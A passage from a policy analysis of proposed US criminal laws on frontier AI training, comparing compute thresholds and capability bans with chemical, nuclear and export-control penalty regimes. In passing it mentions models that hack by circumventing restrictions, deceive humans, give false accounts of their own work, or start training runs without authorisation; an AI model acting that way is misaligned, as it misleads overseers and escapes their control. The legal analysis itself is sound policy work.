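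The bill measures models by training cost instead of operations, so whether it covers a run can depend on the chip price used. At the chip speed used earlier, a run of 5×10^25 operations takes about 35 million chip-hours. At the $2.74 an hour that customers paid in mid-October 2026, the run costs about $95 million, which is below the $100 million threshold and therefore exempt. At the advertised rate of $3.53, it costs about $123 million and is covered. The government would have to publish an official price before a developer could be sure whether such a run was covered. If chips became cheaper, $100 million would buy a larger run, so the bill would exempt more powerful models unless officials updated the threshold.

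Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* to gather evidence about advanced systems before Congress sets permanent rules. Developers would have to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The fine for noncompliance would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. That minimum is less than the $1.6 million a day it costs to rent the 20,000-chip cluster, but the fine could be higher, whereas the other bills cap theirs. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a similar testing programme in her broader proposal for AI legislation, according to a summary from her office, so the idea has some Republican support beyond Hawley.

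Hawley also introduced a bill in 2025 to separate American AI development from China's. It would use the penalties in export-control law, so Congress could create a serious AI offence without writing new ones.

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

The Congress that received these bills ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the Congress elected in November, but they have to start the process again.

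When the superintelligence ban appeared, Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress and lawmakers had struggled to agree even on milder AI rules. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto a bill. Some people in the industry support the ban, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke only for himself.

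Casar has since turned to a narrower proposal. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. Reason reported that, in an interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" on the subject an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republicans. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

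Automated AI research would be difficult to define in law. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, much of it for new models, so a law against any AI contribution to AI research would criminalise most engineers in the field. A law that covered only fully automatic improvement might miss a company that kept one person in the process to approve each step. Drafters could target something an inspector can observe, such as an AI system starting a large training run without a named employee's authorisation.

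### Whether the ban would cover today's models

Schlangen's main criticism in Reason is that the September bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. Some of his evidence comes from the sponsors' September press release, which stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions. The bill lists both abilities as banned traits.

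Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill's wording is "automate or greatly accelerate", so a system that automates research would qualify even without speeding it up.

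The charge is correct on a plain reading. The sponsors might answer that the bill is meant to stop today's most advanced systems, and Casar has stressed that it would not pause all AI. But while a developer could wait for the pause to end, the ban on precursor traits has no end date, and it also covers possession. In the earlier summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the sponsors may expect owners to keep their models legally this way. A clear period for removing them would make the ban much less unfair, although there may be no known way to remove a model's ability to do AI research without also damaging its ability to program.

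American courts might object to the wording. Under the Constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if it fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids or leaves police and prosecutors free to decide that for themselves. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime carried a serious risk of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and guess how dangerous it was. Deciding whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence raises a similar problem, because no one has built a superintelligence and experts disagree about how anyone would.

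*Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition on the campaign site Resistbot, gives a good reply to the vagueness objection, which it attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy: laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and by the time anyone can prove that a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The Supreme Court accepted something like the first point in *Nash v. United States* (1913), when it upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade even though businesspeople had to judge for themselves what was unreasonable.

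The six listed traits are easier to defend than the general phrase "could lead to". Experts can test whether a particular model hacks into computers or helps with weapon design, so a jury would be judging a real system. A court might uphold a conviction based on a listed trait and reject one that relied only on the general phrase. But the listed trait "deceive humans" is very broad. Language models sometimes give false accounts of their own work, so a prosecutor would need to explain which falsehoods count.

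A recklessness standard makes the problem worse. If the law relies on a list of traits, nearly every head of training at a leading developer would meet that standard. Anyone who trains a better model knows there is a serious chance that it will also be better at AI research, and can't measure how much better before training it. Under a compute threshold, by contrast, a manager who suspects that a run will cross the line can avoid liability by checking a log.

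Raising the standard to knowledge would protect these people, but it would also reward companies that avoid testing for the banned traits. One solution is for an official to decide first whether a model has a dangerous trait, and for the law to make defying that decision a crime. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work this way. Specialists then argue in a hearing about what counts as dangerous, and the jury only has to decide whether the accused knew about the order and disobeyed it. However, the official must notice the danger in time, and the FRONTIER Act would not require developers to seek approval before training.

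### Compute as a bright line

A threshold set in operations gives much better notice than a list of traits, because developers can estimate their total in advance and a jury can compare the logged total with the threshold in the statute. Disputes would remain over what to count, but a legislature can settle those with definitions. Capabilities give less notice because developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training, and users sometimes discover abilities that the developer missed.

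The objection is that compute may no longer identify the right models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He also wrote that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

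This is a serious problem for the bills that use 10^26. If Anthropic trained a dangerous model with 9×10^25 operations, the Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it, however strong the evidence of danger. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it. Officials would have to consider an increase at least every two years. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is more flexible, since the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition.

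The superintelligence bill's pause at 10^25 operations holds up better. It matches Anthropic's recommendation, but the margin would shrink. If algorithmic gains are still equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, then in about 21 months, or sooner if progress is faster, a model that takes 5×10^25 operations to train today would take less than 10^25.

Kaplan's statement is good evidence about one company, because Kaplan can see the figures. But Kaplan did not publish a figure for each model, and the strongest may have used more than 10^26 operations. The disclosure is a strong reason to set thresholds well below 10^26 and to let an agency lower them. It is a weaker reason to abandon compute thresholds. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a run of 10^25 operations still costs over $20 million, so few people can attempt one by accident.

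Investigators who relied on public estimates in 2026 might have accused Anthropic of crossing 10^26 with models that had stayed below it.

A combined rule could use compute to determine who must apply for permission, and officials would examine capabilities when deciding whether to grant it. Training without permission would be the crime, so a jury would not have to decide whether a model was superintelligent. The charter system in the Sanders–Casar bill comes close to this, and the bill's supporters could keep that system even if a court struck down the list of precursor traits.

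### Innovation and foreign rivals

Critics also object that a ban would hold back useful technology and let China take the lead. Trump made the second argument to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, saying that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

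Casar answers the first point better than the second. He expects AI to help produce medical breakthroughs, and the pause would not apply to work below 10^25 operations. The trait ban threatens medical research more than the pause does, because a model that is good at designing medicines may also be able to help someone design a biological weapon. Casar also argued that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". This is a fair argument for binding rules, but it leaves open what the United States should do if another country refuses to adopt them.

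The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls, but the American pause would begin immediately, whether or not other countries joined. Congress could instead pass the criminal law now and have it take effect when a treaty does. American developers would then not have to pause alone, but they would also have a reason to lobby against the treaty.

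Even some groups that want tighter rules think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Politico reported that his group had already backed the AI Kill Switch Act.

### What draft treaties would require of national law

Researchers have drafted agreements that address the problem of foreign rivals. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China.

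Each government would have to refrain from training above 10^24 operations and prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. That is a tenth of the pause threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Developers could train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations under monitoring. A separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of an existing model, which a law that counted only the original run would miss.

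These numbers would change who is at risk of prosecution. A run of 10^24 operations costs about $2.35 million at the rental price used earlier, which a small start-up or a university laboratory could afford. The 20,000-chip cluster would finish it in about 35 hours. Inspectors would have almost no time to catch a large developer during the run, so enforcement would depend on controlling the chips beforehand.

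The MIRI draft therefore also requires governments to find and monitor hardware clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running continuously at the speed used earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so owners of smaller clusters could hardly breach the limit on their own. National law would need a second offence of keeping an unregistered cluster. This may well be easier to prove than illegal training, because investigators can count chips in a building even if someone has deleted the logs.

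A third group of rules would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. They are meant to stop better algorithms from undermining the compute limit, the weakness Kaplan's disclosure exposed. They would be the hardest part of the agreement to turn into criminal law, especially in the United States, where the First Amendment protects the publication of scientific ideas. A legislature could more safely punish running secret experiments on large clusters than writing a paper about them.

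Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil made a shorter proposal in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its main provision is a worldwide ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. It also calls for emergency plans, whistleblower protection and negotiations on an international agency to enforce the treaty. Like the cap, the whistleblower clause would need national legislation, because an engineer who reports an illegal training run needs protection from dismissal and trade-secret lawsuits.

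Both proposals leave prison terms and fines to each country. A government could therefore adopt the same compute cap as its rivals but punish violations much more lightly, unless negotiators added a minimum penalty or a duty to prosecute.

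## National laws that carry out the chemical and nuclear weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 member states. Like the draft AI agreements, it lets each government set its own criminal sentences, but its Article VII lists what national law has to contain. It is probably the closest model for a treaty on training compute, because it covers private companies and scientists as well as armies. Its members have also had almost 30 years to pass the laws they promised.

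### What Article VII requires

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids member states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article VII requires each government to impose the same prohibitions at home, "in accordance with its constitutional processes".

Under paragraph 1(a), a state must forbid people and organisations such as companies ("natural and legal persons") to do anything on its territory that the Convention forbids the state itself to do, and must back the ban with criminal penalties. Paragraph 1(c) extends those criminal laws to the state's nationals anywhere in the world. A Dutch chemist who made sarin in a country with no law against it could therefore face prosecution in the Netherlands.

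The duty to cover acts abroad applies only to natural persons, so a government can meet it without being able to prosecute companies for what they do in other countries. This gap would matter more for AI, since developers can rent chips abroad. Some governments have gone further than the Convention requires. Section 3 of the UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies to British nationals and to companies incorporated in the UK, wherever they act.

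Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also promise one another legal assistance, which could mean sharing documents or questioning a witness. *Information About the Convention*, by India's National Authority for the convention, lists this assistance alongside cooperation on safety and the environment. Article VII does not require a state to extradite a suspect.

Each state must set up a National Authority to deal with other members and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's body in The Hague. Each state must also tell the OPCW what laws it has passed to carry out the treaty. The British authority runs a secure database where companies declare their chemicals, and passes the declarations on to the OPCW, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. An authority for training compute could collect developers' totals in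 the same way.

An annex to the Convention requires states to license the facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, a short list of the most dangerous substances, such as sarin and ricin. This requirement resembles a licence for AI training. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it, which exempts small-scale work as a compute threshold does. But a compute threshold becomes outdated in a way the chemical limit does not, because developers can do more with 10^24 operations every year, while 100 grams of sarin is as deadly as it was in 1997.

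### The American implementing act

The Chemical Weapons Convention is "not self-executing", as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Bond v. United States* (2014). It therefore created no enforceable domestic law until Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, 18 months after ratification. The Act made the State Department the National Authority and created two sets of offences, with severe penalties for those involving weapons and light ones for obstructing inspections or neglecting records.

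Section 229 of the US federal criminal code, in the chapter *Chemical Weapons*, makes it a crime to "knowingly" develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. It also covers attempts, conspiracies and helping someone else commit the offence, so the police can act before a weapon is finished. The section applies to conduct in the United States and to American nationals abroad. It also applies to anyone who attacks an American abroad or damages US government property, although Article VII does not require this.

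The Act takes its definition of a national from immigration law, where the word means a citizen or someone else who owes the country permanent allegiance, so a company does not qualify. If Congress copied section 229 into an AI law, an American company whose foreign staff trained a model in Malaysia might escape liability, although an executive who ordered the training from California would have acted on American soil.

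Section 229A allows prison for "any term of years", and life imprisonment or death if the crime kills someone. The Attorney General can also sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, which requires a lower standard of proof and does not rule out a criminal case. For a large developer, $100,000 is trivial. It would cover about an hour and a half of rent for the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example.

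Forfeiture would be a much heavier penalty. A person convicted of a chemical weapons offence loses the property used to commit it, and the court can set a fine of up to twice the profits. Under a similar rule for AI training, a developer that used 20,000 of its own chips would lose $200 million of hardware, even at $10,000 a chip. A developer that rented the chips would lose less, and a cloud provider that knew nothing of the crime would have a good argument for getting them back. The chapter also lets the government obtain an injunction against preparations for the offence, and a similar power would work well for training.

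The penalties for obstruction are in the U.S. Code's title *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. When OPCW inspectors want to visit a plant, the government first asks the owner, who can withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant. For a routine visit, a judge will grant an administrative warrant if the government files the required paperwork. A challenge inspection, which another member state requests because it suspects a violation, requires a criminal search warrant and probable cause.

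Congress set the maximum civil penalty for wilfully blocking an authorised inspection at $25,000, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $48,119, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Each further day counts as a new violation. Congress set the maximum for wilfully failing to keep or submit records at $5,000. A person who knowingly commits either violation can also go to prison for up to a year.

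These amounts would be far too low for AI, since a developer would spend $48,119 renting the 20,000-chip cluster for about 43 minutes. The gap between the two sets of penalties would also be a problem. A chemical weapon leaves residues and a stockpile, but the main evidence of how much compute a developer used is its logs, so a developer that destroyed them might face at most a year in prison instead of a long term. An AI law should therefore punish the destruction of compute records about as severely as unlicensed training.

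Congress also limited inspections. The President may refuse one that could threaten national security, although the Convention gives governments no general right to refuse a challenge inspection. Inspectors also may not send samples to a laboratory outside the United States. A similar national security exception in an AI law could exempt almost every large training run, since the leading developers also supply defence and intelligence agencies.

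### Bond v. United States

Carol Anne Bond was a microbiologist in Lansdale, Pennsylvania. In 2006 her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, announced that she was pregnant, and Bond discovered that her husband was the father. Bond stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and ordered potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, from Amazon. Over about seven months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob. Both chemicals can kill in large doses, but Bond hoped to give Haynes a rash.

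The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. The local police did not act on her calls and eventually told her to try the post office. Postal inspectors put cameras around the house and filmed Bond stealing mail and stuffing potassium dichromate into the muffler of Haynes's car.

Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. Congress had copied the Convention's definition of a chemical weapon into the Act. It covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the person intends it for a peaceful or other permitted purpose. The second charge fitted this wording because revenge is not a permitted purpose. The ABA Journal article *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS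 says* reported that Bond entered a conditional guilty plea, which allowed her to appeal. She received six years in prison.

In June 2014 all nine justices voted to throw out the conviction. According to SCOTUSblog, six held that the Act did not apply to Bond, and three held that it did but was unconstitutional in her case. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the six, reasoned that the states normally handle local crime and that Congress must say so clearly if it wants federal law to take over. He also argued that nobody would describe what Bond did, in ordinary English, as using a chemical weapon, and that the prosecutors' reading would have turned "the detergent under the kitchen sink" into one, as DRI's *The Curious Case of a Jilted Wife's Chemical Weapon* (2014) recounts. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the definition plainly covered Bond and accused the majority of "result-driven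 antitextualism".

Scalia's reading fits the text better, since the definition has no exception for small or domestic attacks. But lower courts follow the majority's approach, and the government can still win convictions under the Act. In *United States v. Fries* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an Arizona man who had released chlorine gas outside the home of former customers.

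A developer charged with training above 10^26 operations would get little help from *Bond*, because a run that costs $235 million is hardly a local matter and a compute threshold doesn't cover anything comparable to household products. The ruling is more relevant to bans based on what a model can do. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a student who downloads a small model that sometimes deceives people might technically possess a banned system. A court that followed *Bond* could ask whether anyone would ordinarily call that model a superintelligence, or a step towards one, and acquit the student. This would prevent absurd prosecutions, but developers would have to wait for a series of cases to learn what the law covers, and Bond's own case ended seven years after her last visit to Haynes's house.

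The New York Times reported that Roberts also avoided ruling on how far Congress's power to carry out treaties extends. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court had held that Congress may pass a law to carry out a valid treaty even if it would otherwise lack the power to do so. Prosecutors had made the question harder by telling the trial court that they were not relying on Congress's power over interstate commerce. An AI law could rest on that power as well as on a treaty, because training a large model is a commercial activity that uses chips, electricity and data from many states. The law would then survive even if a later court narrowed *Missouri v. Holland* or the President withdrew from the treaty.

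Prosecutions under the chemical weapons statute are rare, as Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes. The penalties may deter people, or few people may want chemical weapons. Many more companies want powerful AI models, so the low number of chemical weapons cases is poor evidence that a similar law would make AI developers comply.

### How many states have passed the laws

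Each year the OPCW asks every member about seven basic measures: definitions, controls on listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, jurisdiction over nationals abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a National Authority. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the latest count, and OPCW (2021) gives an earlier one.

| Year | All seven measures | Some | None reported |
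|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 107 | 35 | 47 |
| 2021 | 118 | 40 | 35 |
| 2024 | 128 | 36 | 29 |
| 2025 | 130 | 36 | 27 |

After 28 years, a third of the members still lacked complete laws. The number with all seven measures has risen by about two a year since 2013, and at that pace the remaining 63 states would all have them by about 2058. Of the 27 states in the last column, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft law, but some drafts have been stuck for years. States found it much easier to set up an office than to pass a statute. Every member except Somalia has a National Authority, but only 132 report criminal laws that fully cover their nationals abroad.

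These figures come from the governments themselves. Some members said they had no full overview of their own laws, and some reported less complete laws than the year before. When a state did not answer, the OPCW generally kept that state's earlier entry. The survey covers legislation rather than enforcement, so a country can have all seven measures without ever having investigated anyone. Such a country can also break the Convention itself, as some governments have broken weapons treaties.

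Sixty-three incomplete laws might be less of a problem for a compute treaty than they sound, because a few countries have most of the large data centres. The United States and China would matter far more than Eritrea or Papua New Guinea, the two countries with no known draft. But chips are easier to move than chemical plants, and a developer looking for a country without a law would have many to choose from. The main defence against this would be jurisdiction over nationals and companies abroad, which is among the measures that many states have left out.

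Members' slowness to update their laws for new chemicals is more worrying. In November 2019 they added several families of chemicals to Schedule 1, including the Novichok nerve agents that attackers had used in Salisbury, England, the year before. The change bound all members from June 2020. Five years later, 82 of the 193 had written it into national law and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had either not done so or not told the OPCW that they had. The general ban would still cover anyone who used a Novichok as a weapon, but in some countries the licensing and reporting rules may not apply to these agents.

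A compute threshold would need changing more often than the Convention's list of chemicals. At the rate of algorithmic progress used earlier, the compute needed for a given model falls about a hundredfold in five years, so a state that took five years to adopt a lower threshold would be enforcing one that had lost most of its value. In some countries, the new chemicals took effect automatically. A statute can do this by referring to the Convention's list instead of reprinting it. An AI law could refer to the treaty's current threshold in the same way, although courts in some countries may object to an international body changing the definition of a crime.

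### Security Council Resolution 1540

The Convention binds only its members, but UN Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every UN member. The Council adopted it in 2004, after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted having sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. States must "adopt and enforce" effective laws against private parties that make, acquire, possess, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against those who assist or finance them. They must also account for and guard sensitive materials, and enforce export controls with criminal or civil penalties.

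Resolution 1540 overlaps with Article VII, and OPCW (2026) describes full implementation of the Convention as a contribution to the fight against terrorism. The resolution's main advance is that it expressly requires enforcement. A Security Council committee reviews states' reports but cannot punish states that do nothing, and the resolution sets no minimum sentence.

The UN Security Council could in principle impose a compute limit on every country at once, without waiting for 193 ratifications. However, the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so both would have to agree first. Negotiators would also need a broader definition than the one in Resolution 1540, which covers only people and organisations acting without the lawful authority of any state. A developer that trained a model on its government's instructions would fall outside that definition, though other countries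 may well worry about such a developer most.

### Nuclear penalties and the 20-year comparison

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspections. Unlike Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, nothing in the treaty requires them to pass criminal laws. The United States already had such laws in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

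The US Atomic Energy Act is a better precedent for licensing AI training than the chemical weapons law, because most of what it regulates is legal with permission. Section 57 requires a licence or other authorisation to possess or transfer special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium. Section 101 requires a licence for a reactor. Section 57 also forbids taking part in the production of special nuclear material abroad without authorisation, which restricts the work American engineers can do for foreign programmes. An AI law could likewise require engineers to get authorisation before working on foreign training runs.

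Nuclear regulators also have a way of adding up unlike materials. The strictest security rules apply when a site holds 5,000 grams or more of weapons-usable material, according to this formula:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Two kilograms of plutonium count as much as five kilograms of uranium-235. A compute law could similarly count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one.

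Senator Sanders and Representative Casar compare their bill's maximum of 20 years in prison to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal statutes set several different penalties.

| Conduct | Mental element | Prison |
|---|---|---|
| Holding nuclear material or running a reactor without a licence | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years; up to life if the aim was to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
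| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowledge | At least 25 years, up to life |
| Joining or supporting the nuclear weapons programme of a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism (18 U.S.C. 832) | Wilfulness for joining, knowledge for supporting | Up to 20 years |
| Developing or possessing a radiological weapon (18 U.S.C. 832) | Not stated | Any term of years, or life |
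| Developing, making or possessing a chemical weapon | Knowledge | Any term of years; life or death if someone dies |
| Developing superintelligence, under the Sanders–Casar bill | Recklessness | Up to 20 years |

The comparison holds only for the offence of helping a hostile programme. Developing an atomic weapon, the bill's own example, carries a sentence of at least 25 years, so the bill is more lenient than nuclear law in that case. But the bill's maximum is twice as long as the maximum for unlicensed nuclear activity, which is closer to training a model without a charter.

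The bill is also harsher because recklessness would be enough to convict someone in a superintelligence case, whereas prosecutors in an atomic weapons case must show that the accused knew what they were doing. A head of training who only suspected that the next model might have a banned trait could face a sentence as long as twenty years.

### An Article VII for training compute

The MIRI draft leaves penalties to each government. A fuller article could borrow from the chemical and nuclear laws and fix some of their weaknesses. In outline, each party would agree to do the following.

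1. Make it a crime for any person or company under its jurisdiction to train an AI model above the compute threshold without a licence, knowingly or recklessly.
2. Punish anyone who starts a run intending to cross the threshold without a licence, or who knowingly supplies the chips or money for one.
3. Apply these offences to its nationals and its companies, including the foreign subsidiaries they control, wherever the chips are.
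4. Allow at least ten years in prison for individuals, and fines for companies of at least twice the cost of the run.
5. Use the threshold and counting rules in the treaty's annex, as amended, and give developers notice of changes.
6. Name one authority to issue licences and inspect data centres, and punish the destruction of compute logs as severely as unlicensed training.
7. Preserve evidence for other parties, and either prosecute suspects found on its territory or extradite them.
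8. Publish each year its laws and the number of licences, inspections, prosecutions and penalties.

The ten years in the fourth item match the American maximum sentence for offences involving unlicensed nuclear material. For a run of 10^26 operations, the maximum fine would have to be at least about $470 million. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires its members to set penalties that reflect the "grave nature" of offences such as stealing plutonium, but lets them choose the number of years. Negotiators may prefer that wording because governments dislike having other countries set their sentences, but it would let a country call a modest fine appropriate.

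When the threshold changes, the law needs a rule for training runs already under way. The 20,000-chip cluster takes 145 days to reach 10^26 operations, so even with 90 days' notice of a lower threshold, a developer could start a run lawfully and exceed the new limit before finishing it. The law could require the developer to stop or apply for a licence on the day the change takes effect, without punishing it for training done before then.

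The duty to prosecute or extradite also comes from the nuclear material convention. Several countries refuse to extradite their own citizens, but this rule would at least oblige them to submit the case to their own prosecutors. Countries could also make competing claims. If a Canadian engineer in California ran an illegal training job on chips in Malaysia, all three countries might have jurisdiction, so the treaty should say which has priority. The country where the chips are located could seize the evidence, while the country where the developer has its headquarters could act against the executives.

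Cloud providers would need guidance on what counts as knowingly supplying computing for an unlicensed run. At the start of December 2026, the OPCW published guidelines to help chemical suppliers check their customers and recognise suspicious orders (Indian Chemical News, *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use*, 2026). Similar checks for computing would be simpler in one respect, because a run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million chip-hours, and an order that large is easier to notice. But a customer could split the order among several providers, so the national authority would have to compare their records.

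Negotiators would also have to decide what happens to a party that never passes the law. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts sales of listed chemicals to countries outside the treaty, but a member without a complete statute can keep trading for decades. A compute treaty could bar exports of advanced AI chips to any party until its law was in force. This would give most governments a strong reason to legislate, but would put little pressure on a country that made its own chips.

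## The record of United States export-control penalties

The United States requires a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and it has fined companies and prosecuted people for shipping without one. The offence is exporting a product, not training a model, although the defendants work in the same industry as AI developers and some of the sums are as large as the cost of a training run.

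### Prison, fines and denial orders

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technical knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which of them need a licence and for which destinations. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology.

Under the Act's penalty section, 50 U.S.C. 4819 (govinfo, *Penalties*), a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximums apply to wilful attempts and conspiracies, and to people who help. A company's fine can exceed $1 million, because general federal sentencing law allows a fine of twice what the offender gained from the crime. A convicted person also forfeits the goods, the gross proceeds and any property used in the offence.

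BIS can impose civil penalties without going to court, after offering the company a hearing. The Act caps them at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. That figure still applies because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. The civil penalty clause doesn't mention the violator's state of mind. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted strict liability for civil penalties under an earlier export law, so a company can be fined for an honest mistake.

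A denial order can do more damage than a fine. It bars a company from taking part in any trade covered by the export rules, and one nearly put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE out of business in 2018. BIS can issue a temporary order before proving a case if it thinks a violation is imminent. After a conviction, it can ban the offender from exporting for up to ten years and extend the ban to affiliates and people in positions of responsibility, so an executive cannot keep exporting under a new company name.

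A denial order would hurt an American AI developer less than it hurt ZTE, because the order restricts exports and the developer could still buy chips from a domestic supplier for a domestic data centre. A training law would need an equivalent penalty, such as a ban on buying or renting more than a certain number of chips.

Parts of section 4819 would suit a training law with few changes. The section treats every statement to the Commerce Department about a licence as continuing, so a company has to report in writing if the facts or its intentions change. Under a similar rule, a developer that had told the licensing agency it planned to use 9×10^25 operations would have to report a decision to train for another month. The section also forbids anyone to finance, store, transport or service goods while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. An equivalent rule for training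 would cover an investor who paid for an illegal run and a cloud provider that hosted the finished model.

### Credit for owning up

Most large company cases end in a settlement, so courts seldom test BIS's reading of its own rules. Companies settle partly to avoid a denial order. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, the base amount of the fine is lower if the company reported the violation before the government found it, and higher if the violation was "egregious", BIS's term for wilful, reckless or especially harmful conduct. Officials then adjust the amount for cooperation, past record and similar factors.

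A training law could copy this scheme and treat the cost of the compute as the value of the transaction. An unlicensed run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $235 million, would then have the following base amounts.

| Violation | Company reported it | Company did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to $117.5 million (half the value) | Up to $235 million (the full value) |
| Egregious | Up to $235 million (half the maximum) | Up to $470 million (the maximum) |

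The $470 million in the last cell is twice the compute cost, the most that BIS could demand for a single violation. The figure would be $380 million at the lower rental rate used earlier and $490 million at the higher one. A developer that owned its chips would argue for an even smaller number, since its own costs are below the market rent.

The definition of value matters far more than the rental price. Export law measures a transaction by what the customer paid, and a developer that trains a model for itself has no customer. If a court decided that a training run was not a transaction, the maximum penalty would fall to the fixed sum of $374,474, which would rent a cluster of 20,000 chips for about five and a half hours. Even if the law counted each day of the 145-day run as a separate violation, the fixed sums would total only $54 million. Drafters who borrow the export formula should therefore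 define the value of a run as the market price of the computing it used.

Disclosure halves the base amount in both rows. A company that cared only about the fine would come forward only if it thought the chance of being caught was above one half. The Justice Department's National Security Division also generally does not prosecute a company that reports a possible crime to it, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Telling BIS alone does not qualify, so a company that wants both benefits has to report to both.

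The best evidence about AI training is in the developer's own logs, so some reward for disclosure seems essential. The reward should be smaller for a developer that reports only after finishing the model, because by then it has what it wanted.

### Seagate

In August 2020 BIS extended its controls on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to many goods made outside the United States with American technology. Three companies could make the hard drives Huawei needed, and two of them publicly stopped selling to it. The third, the California company Seagate, announced that it would continue and became Huawei's only hard drive supplier.

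Between 17 August 2020 and 29 September 2021, Seagate supplied Huawei with about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion, according to BIS (2023). It also repeatedly extended Huawei's credit, by more than $1 billion in total, which let Huawei buy more drives. On 19 April 2023, BIS imposed a $300 million penalty, the largest it had ever set on its own, along with several years of audits and a suspended five-year denial order. The order would take effect only if Seagate broke the terms of the settlement.

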